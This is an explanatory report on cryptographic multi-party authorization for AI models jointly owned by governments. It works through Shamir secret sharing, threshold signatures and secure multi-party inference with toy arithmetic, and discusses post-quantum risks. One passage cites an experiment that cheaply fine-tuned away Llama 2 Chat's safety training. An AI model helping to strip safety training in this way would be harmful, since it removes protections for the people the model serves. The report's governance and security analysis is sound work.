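# Cryptographic multi-party authorization for deploying, fine-tuning and instructing jointly controlled AI models

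## What governments would be trying to lock

Under cryptographic multi-party authorization, a computer system carries out certain actions only after several independent parties approve them, and whoever runs the machine cannot skip the approval. Firms that look after large sums of cryptocurrency already use this approach so that no single employee can send the money. Some AI governance researchers want to apply the same principle to AI. If several governments jointly owned a powerful AI model, they might want a guarantee that none of them could run, alter or command it alone.

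*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes a project with nine founding members that puts half of its computing power in the United States and spreads the rest among the other founders. Eight of the nine governments would therefore have paid for a jointly owned model that sits largely in buildings they do not control, and that American police, but not Canadian police, could enter. A treaty would forbid the host state (the government on whose territory the computers stand) from taking over the model, but the other eight would like a takeover to be impossible, or at least slow and obvious.

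No such project exists, but America's allies already depend on a host state for AI. For 18 days in June 2026, two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 models, were unavailable worldwide because of the US government (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) describes the alarm of European and Canadian leaders at the sudden export ban. In October, *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) still listed the shutoff among the reasons Europe wants its own AI. Governments have also begun to ask for shared institutions, though nothing close to joint ownership. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body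 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

In the June episode, a host state cut others off. MacAskill worries about the opposite, a host state that keeps the model running for itself. Joint approval mainly addresses the second danger. In a well-built system, requiring signatures from eight governments can stop a model from running, but it cannot prevent the host state from cutting power to the building.

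### Three acts that need permission, and four places for a lock

Deploying a model means running it where people or other software can use it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples to change its behaviour. Instructing means telling a running model what to do, usually in plain language. This includes the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user's request, and the choice of which tools the model may use.

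Joint approval of deployment achieves little if each government can still fine-tune and instruct the model on its own. Nine governments could jointly approve a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack, and a week later one of them could have a fine-tuned version that does not refuse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers used $200 and one graphics chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had published for anyone to download. The altered model complied with harmful requests in the vast majority of cases. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards, but there is no reason to think that changing a model has stopped being vastly cheaper than making one.

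Instructing is harder to define. One government could order a thousand copies of the approved model to look for weaknesses in a partner's power grid without changing the model or making an unauthorized deployment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" on AI development, has a similar gap in its scheme for locking trained models. The scheme can delay a model's release or make it conditional on outside approval, but it does not prevent a lab from misusing the model on its own premises.

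The obvious place to put a lock is on the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well. Anyone with a readable copy and enough computers can then run the model without permission. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, make a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive, and nobody can recall the file once someone has copied it.

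Chips are bulkier than model weights, and few firms can make them. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through computing power on this difference, because data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to share. Engineers could in principle build an AI chip that won't run without a signed permission. One such design, flexHEG, adds a checking processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to the chip. The lock would stay with the chip wherever it went, but it wouldn't stop a government that had stolen the weights from running them on ordinary chips.

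Governments could also try to lock the training process. Fine-tuning is the same kind of computation as the original training, only much smaller, so a lock that requires joint approval before a training run begins could in principle apply to both. In practice, a rule that covers only enormous runs will miss a $200 fine-tuning run.

The last candidate is the channel that carries instructions to a running model. A checking program on that channel could pass on only the standing instructions that enough governments have approved. Governance researchers have written far more about weights and training runs than about this channel, even though a government that already has legitimate access to the model would do its damage through it.

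### The cryptography, from zero

Encryption scrambles data with a key, a secret number too long for anyone to guess. A common standard uses keys of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. A computer with the key can restore the readable original, called plaintext. Without the key, the scrambled file looks like noise. The owners of an encrypted model can therefore guard a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights. But a chip running a model in the ordinary way needs the plaintext weights for its calculations, so something has to unscramble them first, and from then on they exist in readable form on a machine in some country's territory.

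A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and for the hash functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Governments can therefore approve a model by its hash without each holding a copy, and a machine can check whether a file is the approved model.

Digital signatures use a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret, and working out the private key from the public one would take impossibly long. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key approved that exact message. If Canada signs "run the model with fingerprint X in data centre Y until 1 March", changing March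 to May would make the signature invalid.

A signature is evidence of approval, and it has force only where a machine checks for it and stops if it is missing. Much of the difficulty in this subject concerns who built that machine, who can open it, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

The last idea is k-of-n authorization, the rule that an act needs approval from at least k out of n key holders. A two-thirds requirement among nine founders is a six-of-nine rule. A chip could enforce it by counting six valid signatures. Alternatively, secret sharing can split one key into nine pieces so that any six recover it. Cryptographers use the term "access structure" for the full list of combinations of key holders that are enough to act. Governments could accept any six founders, or require that the six include at least one from Asia.

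### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's note gives a concrete example, with names and percentages. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans do, more cheaply than humans can. It would be modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, governments began negotiating Intelsat's definitive agreements in 1969, the agreements took effect in 1973, and Intelsat was privatized in 2001. Intelsat's members shared all the technical information, but members of an AGI project might not. A reply in the online discussion of that essay suggests giving members encrypted chunks of the model's weights instead of the full weights.

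The founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would get 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, though companies among them would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide most questions alone. MacAskill acknowledges this and defends it on the ground that the United States would not join on worse terms.

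Major decisions include what the model should be trained to value, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. For these, the main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The difference matters a lot to smaller founders, because votes depend on financial contributions, while the founder requirement counts each founder equally.

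Two technical measures would back the voting rules in case the United States took over the data centres once AGI exists. The leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The weights would also be encrypted, with parts distributed to each founder, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders.

MacAskill proposes the encryption measure only "if technically feasible", which is a significant condition. The mathematics of splitting a key so that any six of nine holders can decrypt is old and well understood. But the split key protects the weights only until the first vote to decrypt succeeds. After that, unless the founders can run a model without exposing it, readable weights will be in the memory of data centres, half of them American, and the eight founders other than the United States will have to rely on their kill switches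 again. The United States might plausibly refuse the kill switches, as MacAskill admits. Under the milder fallback, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

The plan's list of major decisions includes deployment, but it covers fine-tuning only by implication, where it changes the values that the founders agreed on. The list omits day-to-day instructions, so a simple majority, in other words the United States, would decide them. The draft treaty partly compensates by requiring that the constraints on the model's "constitution" keep it from being loyal to any one country or person. That puts the safeguard in the model's training instead of the channel used to instruct it, so it holds only as long as the training works and nobody quietly fine-tunes it away.

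MacAskill presents the note as work in progress on a line of research that MacAskill does not plan to pursue, and calls its specifics "almost certainly off-base". MacAskill only tentatively believes that an international project is the best feasible option, mainly because the arrangement would be so unusual, a committee of governments may decide badly and slowly, and the project could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. Since first writing the note, MacAskill has grown more doubtful for two reasons. MacAskill now puts more weight on the possibility that any "intelligence explosion" driven by software alone, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would be fairly muted, and thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. These doubts weaken the case for the project but don't affect the reasoning about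 locks, since any group of governments that built a joint model for some other reason would face the same question about the host state.

### Where the idea came from

The technical idea predates the political discussion of it. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues asked whether two or more parties could train a model together so that each had to consent to every use and every training step. They knew of two existing methods, homomorphic encryption, which computes on numbers that stay encrypted, and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own input hidden. Both were far too slow for large models. By their figures, each multiplication took over 1,000 times the normal computation with the first method and over 24 times with the second.

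So Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed something cruder. Alice holds the model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs her layer and sends the output to Bob, who finishes the calculation, works out the error and sends corrections back. Neither can use or train the model without the other. But Alice might retrain the part she lacks, so the arrangement's security depends on how much computation that would take. She also has no say over what the model is asked to do, except by refusing to take part.

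*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, applied the idea to institutions under the name "shareable execution control". Two institutes that distrust each other might each grant the other some direct control over its use of a new AI technology. The simplest version is a computer that will not run a program until several users have typed their passwords. The agenda also raised two objections that any such scheme has to answer. Partners who disagree about whether the system is working properly may shut it down so often that nobody wants to share it. And once a society depends on the system, the power to threaten a shutdown, which MacAskill's plan would give to nine governments, is itself dangerous in the wrong hands.

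By 2024, attention had moved from the model to the hardware. Sastry and colleagues described a "start switch" for large training runs and other big AI jobs, which several parties would control through digital votes and vetoes. Modified chips would begin processing only once every party had cryptographically signed the workload. They compared this with permissive action links, the devices that keep a nuclear weapon locked until several authorized people act. The comparison is imperfect, since those people normally serve one government. Sastry and colleagues call the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They warn that although spreading vetoes around stops a reckless actor, it also gives every veto holder enormous power over technical progress. They also note that parties can't vote sensibly on a training run without knowing what is in it, and the details may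 be secret.

Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which appeared more widely in July 2025, uses the same mechanism for a different purpose. (Haydn Belfield was also a lead author on the Sastry paper.) Here multiparty control is one of several features built into chips under a non-proliferation agreement. It is meant to make smuggled chips useless, because they would never receive the required approvals. Belfield describes it as "akin to distributing a veto". The same paper sketches a US-led project with allies and companies, and the 2025 version discusses two ways of giving members access to the finished model. Users could reach it remotely, or the project could transfer it to a licensed body in each participating state. Transferring the model would end joint control unless the weights stayed locked after they arrived.

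A start switch for training fits the nine governments' problem poorly. It was designed to stop dangerous models from being built, but their model already exists and the danger lies in who uses it. In that respect, the 2018 paper is closer to what they need than most later work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) continued that earlier line of work, listing "shared model governance" as an unsolved problem and mentioning collaboration between state-backed institutes as a possible use. It found little work on splitting models, slowdowns of around 100 times even for the best encrypted methods, and only hypothetical schemes based on secure enclaves, the protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from the machine's owner.

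No prototype of the hardware version exists either, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The paper rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and puts multiparty control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". Its open questions include how to manage the keys, who can be a signatory, how much delay the approvals would add, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

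### Who may act and who can

A treaty determines who is allowed to deploy, fine-tune or instruct the model, while a lock determines who is able to, and the two can differ. If a government breaks the treaty, the others can protest, impose sanctions or leave. If the weights were stored in plaintext on American servers, the United States could deploy the model without a single foreign vote, in breach of the two-thirds rule. Conversely, under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States and a handful of later investors could lawfully win a deployment vote against all eight other founders but be unable to decrypt the weights, because the lock counts founders rather than the shares used in treaty votes.

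## Splitting a key so that no government holds it

MacAskill's plan would give each founder a part of the key that decrypts the model. The method for doing this comes from Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every possible group of five needs one lock that it cannot open, which requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's method instead encodes the secret in a curve.

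### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so counting past 10 starts again at 0. Canada receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 10. Japan receives the value at x = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. Germany receives the value at x = 3, which is 16, or 5 modulo 11. The secret is the value at x = 0, which the dealer gives to nobody.

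Two points determine a line, so any two governments can work backwards to the key. From Canada's point to Japan's, the value goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from Canada's 10 gives 7, the key. Japan and Germany also find a change of 3 per step, and going back two steps from Japan's 2 gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Canada's and Germany's points are two steps apart and their values differ by −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the change per step is again 3 and the key is again 7.

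From its own share, Canada knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10, and if it were 4, the slope would have to be 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer picked the slope at random, so Canada's share leaves every secret as likely as it was before. Most cryptography could be broken with enough computation, but no amount of computation would reveal the secret from Canada's share alone.

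For a six-of-nine rule, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients, f(x) = s + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵, and uses a very large prime number in place of 11. Any six points determine the curve, while five are consistent with every possible secret. To recover the secret, the participating holders multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weight for the holder at position i is the product, over every other participating holder j, of j/(j − i). For Canada and Japan, the weights are 2 and −1 and the shares are 10 and 2, so the sum is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public. Threshold signatures use the same weights.

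Shamir thought the scheme ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". The paper's examples are company executives, but the description also fits MacAskill's nine founders rather well.

### One short key for a very long file

A Shamir share is as long as the secret it comes from. If the founders split a one-terabyte weights file directly, each would get a terabyte of random-looking data, and six of them would have to combine their shares before anyone could run the model. Splitting the 32-byte key that encrypts the file is much easier. Each share then fits on a smart card, and every member's data centre can hold a copy of the encrypted file. A stolen copy is useless without six shares.

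Splitting the key does not protect against copies of the weights made before they were encrypted. The computers that train the model and the one that encrypts the weights have to hold them in readable form, so an engineer in the host state could keep a copy. No cryptographic method can prove that somebody has deleted a file, so the founders would have to watch the training cluster throughout the run.

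### Generating a key that nobody has seen

In the example above, the dealer knew that the secret was 7. Nine governments are unlikely to agree on a dealer, and with distributed key generation they do not need one. Each government acts as dealer for a secret of its own. The joint secret is the sum of these secrets, but nobody ever computes it.

| Dealer and its private line | To Canada (x = 1) | To Japan (x = 2) | To Germany (x = 3) |
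|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Japan: 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Germany: 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total modulo 11: 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Each government sees only its own line and column, and adds up the column to get its share. Canada gets 10, Japan 2 and Germany 5, the same shares as before. No government sees the line 7 + 3x, which is the sum of the three governments' lines.

A government could cheat by sending a partner a wrong number, and the partner would find out only when its share failed. So each government also publishes a disguised copy of its line, made by raising 2 to the power of each coefficient, this time modulo 23. (Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, so the check is consistent with the arithmetic used for the shares.) Canada's coefficients 2 and 1 become 4 and 2. Japan, which received the number 4 from Canada, checks that 2⁴ equals 4 × 2². Both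 are 16, so the number Japan received is correct.

Anyone can also multiply the disguised first coefficients of the three lines: 4 × 16 × 2 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. That is 2⁷, the disguised form of the joint secret. The three governments now have a public key, 13, whose private key none of them knows. Careful versions of the protocol require every government to commit to its numbers before any of them reveals theirs, because otherwise the last one to publish could choose its line to influence the result.

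Recovering 7 from 13 is easy here because there are only eleven possibilities to try. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve, which support the same kind of calculation with roughly 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Working backwards is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the whole construction depends on nobody being able to solve it at that scale.

### Signing without putting the key together

Shamir also proposed using split keys for signing. Three executives would insert cards holding shares of the company's signature key into a machine, which would rebuild the key, sign the cheque and then destroy the key. Everyone has to trust that the machine destroys it. A threshold signature removes the need for this machine because the holders produce the signature from their separate shares without rebuilding the key.

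The best-known recent design is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specified for the Internet Research Task Force in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. The holders exchange messages twice to produce a signature. If Canada, Japan and Germany each hold a share and any two shares are enough to sign, Canada and Japan can sign a permission while Germany is unreachable.

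In the first round, each government picks a fresh secret number and publishes it in disguised form. Canada picks 4 and publishes 2⁴ = 16. Japan picks 5 and publishes 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. Multiplying 16 by 9 gives 144, which is 6 modulo 23. Both governments hash this 6 together with the public key and the exact text of the permission. In this example, the hash is 3.

In the second round, each government multiplies the hash by its weight and its share, then adds its fresh number. Canada sends 4 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 64, which is 9 modulo 11. Japan sends 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. The sum is 19, which is 8 modulo 11, so the finished signature is the pair (6, 8).

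A chip that has only the public key, 13, can check the signature. It computes 2⁸ = 256, which is 3 modulo 23, and 6 × 13³, which is also 3 modulo 23. Because the two match, the holders of the key shares must have approved that text. Nobody calculated the private key, 7. Japan saw Canada's 9, but Canada's fresh random number hid its share of the key.

Real FROST gives each signer two fresh numbers and ties them to the message and the list of signers. Without this binding, a dishonest participant who ran many signings at once could combine the results into a signature on something nobody had approved. Signers must never reuse these numbers, because doing so can expose a share of the key. RFC 9591 covers signing but leaves generating keys without a dealer to other protocols, so a treaty organisation would have to specify and test that part separately.

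The *FROST Interactive Explainer* notes that the resulting signature is indistinguishable from one made by a single person. This is convenient for a large fleet of chips, which need to store only one public key, but governments may dislike it. If the nine had a dispute over a deployment, the signature would not reveal which six had agreed to it. Alternatively, each chip could store nine public keys and check for six ordinary signatures. This takes a little more space but records who approved, which seems better for states that do not trust each other.

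### When a member joins, leaves or loses a share

A treaty may last for decades, and its membership will change. Shamir pointed out that a dealer can issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new curve through the same value at x = 0. If the new line is 7 + 7x, Canada's share becomes 3, Japan's 10 and Germany's 6. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong secret. For example, Germany's old 5 and Canada's new 3 give 2 instead of 7. A thief who steals one share this year and another next year therefore cannot recover the secret if the holders have changed their shares in between.

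The holders can reissue the shares without a dealer. Canada's share times its weight is 20, which is 9 modulo 11, and Japan's is −2, which is also 9. The two add up to 18, which is 7, the secret. Each government splits its 9 into shares for the new members, and each new member adds up the shares it receives. The new group can have a different size and threshold, but the secret and the public key stay the same, so no chip needs an update. A government that has lost its share can get a new one in the same way. If fewer than k working shares remain, nobody can reissue the shares or recover the key, so the risk of losing shares affects how high to set the threshold.

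Expelling a member is harder because, as Shamir observed, a share is gone only once its holder has made it inaccessible even to itself, and a departing government has no reason to do that. Resharing gets around this if the remaining governments destroy their old shares. Under a six-of-nine rule, the old shares are useless if at most five survive anywhere. If six survive, including copies an intelligence service made, they still open everything the old key opened.

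### A signature can expire and a decrypted file cannot

The same split key can sign or decrypt, with very different consequences. A signature approves one text. If the governments sign a permission to run the model in one data centre until 1 March, the host state must ask again to run it after that, and four of the nine governments can refuse by not signing. The governments can sign a new permission every week for twenty years without the key ever existing in one place.

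Splitting the decryption key protects the weights only until they are first decrypted. After that, whoever receives the readable copy can use it without the other founders. Resharing the key afterwards does not help, because the readable copy no longer depends on it, and the founders cannot attach conditions to weights they have already released.

The split decryption key that MacAskill proposes therefore suits decisions that governments intend to be final, such as restoring the model from a backup after a fire or giving the weights to every member. For ordinary operation, the founders need a machine that requires a new signature for each use and prevents its owner from reading the weights between uses. Under one proposal, the holders would release their shares only to a secure enclave, so they would have to trust the chip's maker instead of each other.

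### The internet's root key

ICANN, the non-profit organisation in California that coordinates the domain name system, has worked this way with international key holders since 2010. The system turns names like example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use, and a chain of digital signatures lets a computer check that an address is genuine. The chain ends in a single root key, which ICANN keeps inside tamper-resistant signing devices at two sites, El Segundo in California and Culpeper in Virginia.

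Four times a year, ICANN staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites and use the root key to sign the working keys for a coming quarter. Each site has seven volunteers, from various countries, who hold the keys to deposit boxes that contain smart cards. At least three of the seven must take part before a device can sign. Another seven volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backup, and restoring the backup would require five of them. The staff follow a written script, stream the event online and publish the recordings.

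In February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, the staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. The volunteers had already travelled. Locksmiths opened the safe, and the ceremony took place a few days late. Internet users noticed nothing because the existing signatures were valid for weeks longer. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so some of them posted their deposit-box keys to the staff, who held the April ceremony with a minimal crew while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff also signed nine months' worth of keys at that ceremony so that nobody would have to travel for the rest of the year.

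Both episodes are encouraging about reliability, but less so for a government that worries about its host. The system survived the spring of 2020 because the key holders agreed to let the staff act for them and to extend the permissions from three months to nine. Partners who distrusted each other might well have refused. The volunteers also only control access to the devices that store the complete root key, at two sites in the same country, and a locksmith can open the safes. The real protection is that misuse would be public and the rest of the world could stop trusting the key, whereas a secret deployment of an AI model would not be visible in this way.

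### Keys that outlive their mathematics

Quantum computers do not weaken Shamir's splitting, because one share leaves every possible secret equally likely however much computing power an attacker has. The cipher that would protect the weights file is nearly as secure against them. A quantum computer would cut the strength of a 256-bit key for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, to about 128 bits, which is still too strong to break. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) includes an improved attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher.

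Public keys are the part of the system that becomes less secure over time. According to Connolly and colleagues, FROST needs only a hash function and a suitable group, meaning a set of numbers or curve points in which a certain calculation is hard to reverse. Most threshold schemes in use today depend on that difficulty, and a large quantum computer would remove it. No such computer exists, so for years the threat looked distant.

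On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should resist quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that AI companies had privately warned the government first. The discoveries behind the warnings concern cryptography now in use and have not been published. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance lists algorithms to remove without any claim that anyone has broken them, and that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat".

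The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and for a family of signatures that includes the popular Ed25519. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded from this list that 256-bit curves are probably much weaker than everyone had thought, even against ordinary computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already preferred the larger curves and the list might look the same without any new attack.

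Hurst has a point about the list, but newer evidence has appeared. Schneier (2026) reported in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that, according to a "reliable source", the 256-bit curve P-256 is broken in the cryptographers' sense, meaning weaker than its designers intended. In Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the browser's security team announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. This gives website owners only three and a half months to replace their certificates, which suggests that Google had a serious reason for the change.

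The most specific rumour is that a new algorithm reduces the security of a 256-bit elliptic curve from 128 bits to about 85. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) estimates that breaking one key would then cost around $100 million, with a rough range of $10 million to $1 billion. That cost would protect most bitcoin owners, but each member that jointly owns an AI model could afford it. If the rumour is true, a six-of-nine FROST key on such a curve could be used by any six members, or by any one member with $100 million to spend. RFC 9591 defines FROST for five groups, four of which are of this size.

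It is also unclear what an attacker would need besides the public key. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) raises the possibility of many signatures from one device, or a huge table that the attacker computes once. Founders who renewed permissions weekly would produce those signatures, and a table would let the attacker break every key after the first with little extra computation.

The AI companies told the US government about the discovery. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists. It also quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare saying that he had been briefed and could not share the details. In a joint project with the same membership, the host state would have known about a weakness in the cryptography before most of its partners did.

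### Post-quantum locks

The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, the signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST published in 2024. It relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain points are very hard to find. An ML-DSA key is awkward to split because the partial signatures can't just be added up, as they are in the FROST example. An ML-DSA signer has to discard any attempt that would leak something about the key, and typically tries several times before one passes. Six signers would have to decide together whether to discard each attempt, and keep the failed attempts hidden.

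By 2025, researchers had found ways to split an ML-DSA key among several signers and still produce signatures that an ordinary ML-DSA checker accepts. The fastest protocols were for groups of up to about six signers, and larger groups needed much more communication. NIST has invited proposals for threshold schemes, but ML-DSA has no settled counterpart to RFC 9591 yet. That hardly matters for this purpose, because a chip can check separate signatures and count the valid ones. Six ML-DSA signatures at the highest security level take up less than 28 kilobytes. With separate signatures, the founders would lose the single unchanging public key, and the chips would need a new list of keys whenever the membership changed.

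Lattices may not be any safer. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because the post-quantum schemes are newer and less studied, and so perhaps more exposed to cryptanalysis by AI. Two results give this concern some support. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that researchers using one of its models had significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. On 30 November, the company published a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice that ML-DSA uses.

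That second result is less alarming than it sounds. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gains its advantage when one dimension of the lattice, the degree, becomes extremely large. ML-DSA fixes the degree at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding more components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an independent group of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest standard versions, vastly more than older attacks need. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but it is not yet known whether any improvement will carry over to a degree of 256. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident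 in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

Valsorda finds the episode somewhat reassuring because the AI companies have evidently been attacking ML-DSA and this is the best result they have published. That seems right for now, but it is weak assurance for a lock that has to hold for twenty years. CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems whose parts engineers can swap quickly. A chip could follow the first two recommendations with little overhead. It could require two signatures from each government, one with ML-DSA and one with a scheme that relies only on hash functions, so that an attacker would have to break both schemes.

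The third is harder. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) uses "crypto agility" for the capabilities needed to replace algorithms in software and hardware without interrupting operations. Replacement can be slow. ICANN created the first root key in 2010 and replaced it in 2018, a year later than planned because some of the world's servers did not seem ready for the new one. An AI chip could never change a public key burned into its circuits. If the chip accepts updates instead, whoever can approve an update can replace the key, so updates need at least as many signatures as the actions the key controls. An attacker can forge those signatures too if the old signature scheme has already failed, so the backup key has to be in the chip when it leaves the factory.

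Governments also need to consider that rivals can record encrypted key shares now and decrypt them later. Suppose the founders send each other shares over channels that rely on 256-bit elliptic curves, and somebody stores the traffic. If those curves are broken in 2032, the eavesdropper can read six shares from the same year and rebuild the key. Resharing before then does not help, and neither does encrypting the weights again with a new key if the eavesdropper also kept the old encrypted file. The founders can replace a signature scheme when it weakens, but the encryption of the shares has to be strong enough from the start.

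## Running a model whose weights nobody holds whole

If the founders decrypt the weights to run the model, they have to trust whoever runs it. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) avoids the decryption. Each government holds a random-looking share of every weight, the governments calculate together on their shares, and only the model's answer becomes readable. A host state that seized the data centre on its territory would get only numbers that are useless without the other governments' shares. A partner that objected to some use of the model could stop calculating.

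Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1980s. The difficulty is that it makes a model very slow.

### One multiplication in two countries

Running a language model mostly means multiplying the numbers that represent the prompt by the weights and adding up the results, layer after layer. Suppose one weight is 2, one input is 4, and Canada and Japan want to multiply them without either seeing the weight. Additive sharing is simpler than Shamir's curves, because the shares are just random numbers that add up to the secret. With arithmetic modulo 11 again, the two governments might hold these numbers:

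| | Canada | Japan | Total modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Input | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Random number a | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Random number b | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| c = a × b | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Adding the weight to the input takes no communication. Canada adds 9 and 7 to get 5, Japan adds 4 and 8 to get 1, and 5 + 1 is 6, the right answer.

Multiplying is harder, because the full product includes Canada's 9 times Japan's 8, and neither government can calculate that alone. The usual method, which *SecureRouter* (2026) describes, uses up the three random numbers in the lower half of the table. Each government subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight, which gives Canada 6 and Japan 2. They send each other these results and add them to get 8. They do the same with the input and b, which gives Canada 4 and Japan 2, and add those to get 6. The 8 and the 6 reveal nothing about the weight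 or the input, because neither government knows a or b.

Each government then takes its share of c, adds 8 times its share of b, and adds 6 times its share of a. One of them, say Canada, also adds 8 × 6. Canada gets 8 + 24 + 18 + 48 = 98, which is 10 modulo 11. Japan gets 4 + 48 + 12 = 64, which is 9. These add up to 19, which is 8 modulo 11, the correct product of 2 and 4. Each government holds only a share of the product, so they can go on to the next step.

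Real systems do this with whole tables of weights and much larger numbers. They need fresh random numbers each time, because reusing one would reveal the difference between two secrets. Most fast systems get them from a trusted dealer. If that dealer told Canada that a was 5, Canada could add it to the 8 and recover the weight. Governments that could not agree on a dealer for their key would have to produce the random numbers jointly, which is much slower.

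### Why the small steps cost most

Between the multiplications, a model applies functions that are not simple sums or products. An activation function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions. Both depend on how large a number is, which no government can tell from its own share, so the governments have to exchange many messages to compute them.

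An ordinary chip does these steps with very little computation, but under MPC they dominate. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that they take up over 88% of the time and traffic in the most efficient settings, for a prompt of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). *MPCACHE* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the overhead to softmax, whose share grows quickly as the text gets longer.

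A newer technique, function secret sharing, reduces the messages the governments must exchange. A dealer prepares two matching keys for each step. The governments reveal only the sum of the input and a random number, each applies its own key to that sum, and the two results are shares of the answer. Each key can be used only once and takes up a lot of storage.

### Governments that snoop and governments that cheat

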